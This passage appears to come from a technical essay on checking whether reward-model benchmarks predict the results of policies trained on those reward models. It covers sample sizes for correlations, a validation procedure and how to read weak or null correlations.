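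The source of the test cases made a clearer difference. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the policies' results much less well than accuracy on test cases built from the prompts used in training. A developer who knows the training prompts should draw test cases from them, but keep the labelled test pairs out of the reward model's training data.

### A validation procedure

A developer with two or three candidate reward models can train a policy on each and compare the results, which is simpler than checking whether test scores correlate with policy performance. That check is worthwhile for a test set that will guide many later choices.

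The number of reward models limits what this check can show. The table gives the approximate number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5% significance level.

| True correlation | Reward models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.3 | 85 |

Twenty reward models is a reasonable minimum. Adding test cases doesn't make up for having too few models, because it only makes each model's measured accuracy more precise. Showing that one measure predicts policy performance better than another usually takes even more models.

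The procedure could run as follows.

1. Write down the classes, the measures and the outcome before training any policy.
2. Collect at least 20 reward models that resemble the ones the test will have to compare. They should differ in base model, training data and amount of data, since models that differ only in label noise may make accuracy look too good.
3. Run the best-of-n probe on all of them, and measure their reward variance on the starting policy.
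4. Train at least three policies per reward model from the same starting point, with the same settings and different random seeds. Train some on the true reward as a control, if it is available.
5. Measure the true reward at fixed intervals, with labels from people, a verifier or a judge unrelated to the reward models.
6. Choose the most promising measure on half of the reward models, then check it on the other half.

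With 20 reward models, this means 60 training runs. Shang and colleagues did 156 runs on small language models, so 60 is feasible at that size, but a result for a small policy may not hold for a large one.

#### What to correlate

The main measure should be the rank correlation between the test score and the true reward at the end of training. A separate correlation should cover the fall in true reward from its peak, because a test may predict how much a policy gains without predicting whether it later collapses.

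Results for each class are also necessary, because a test can predict a policy's average score perfectly and still fail to predict a drop in one class. One judge that Lai and colleagues trained raised its policy's average over eight tests from 53.9 to 57.6, but the policy's score on a mathematics competition fell from 67.6 to 58.3.

Testers should also report how much true reward is lost by choosing the reward model with the highest test score. If that model raises the true reward by 8 points and the best model raises it by 10, the loss is 20%. This is often closer to what a developer wants to know than a correlation is.

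Other ranking measures can make weak evidence look strong. The benchmark by Ma and colleagues had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results, but it scored 0.92 on NDCG, a measure from search engines that gives extra weight to the top of the list. NDCG can't be negative when all the values it adds up are positive, so a score of 0.92 is much weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.92 would be.

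A few very bad reward models can produce a high correlation even if the test can't rank the good ones, as in RewardBench 2's training experiment. Testers should therefore recalculate the correlation without the worst models.

#### What a null result means

A correlation near zero from nine reward models has a 95% interval from about −0.66 to 0.66, which is compatible with both a useful test and a misleading one. With 50 models, a correlation of 0.05 has an interval from −0.23 to 0.32. That is good evidence that the test can't rank these models well, though the test may still detect much worse ones.

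Testers should check for other causes of a weak correlation before giving up on a test. If the reward models have nearly the same accuracy, there is too little variation in accuracy to correlate with outcomes. If policies trained on the same reward model differ widely, that noise will lower the measured correlation. For example, when half the variation in outcomes comes from the random seed, a true correlation of 0.8 shrinks to about 0.57. Averaging over more training runs per reward model will bring it back up.

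As with retraining from scratch, if the policies trained on the true reward fail, that suggests a problem with the training settings. If policies trained on only some of the reward models fail to raise even the reward those models predict, low reward variance is a likely cause.

The most useful check is to measure the reward models' accuracy again on responses from the trained policies. If the new accuracy predicts the training outcomes and the old accuracy didn't, the test set was missing the situations that training led to, and those responses should go into its next version. If neither predicts the outcomes, adding more cases of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the developer will have to keep choosing reward models by training a policy on each one.
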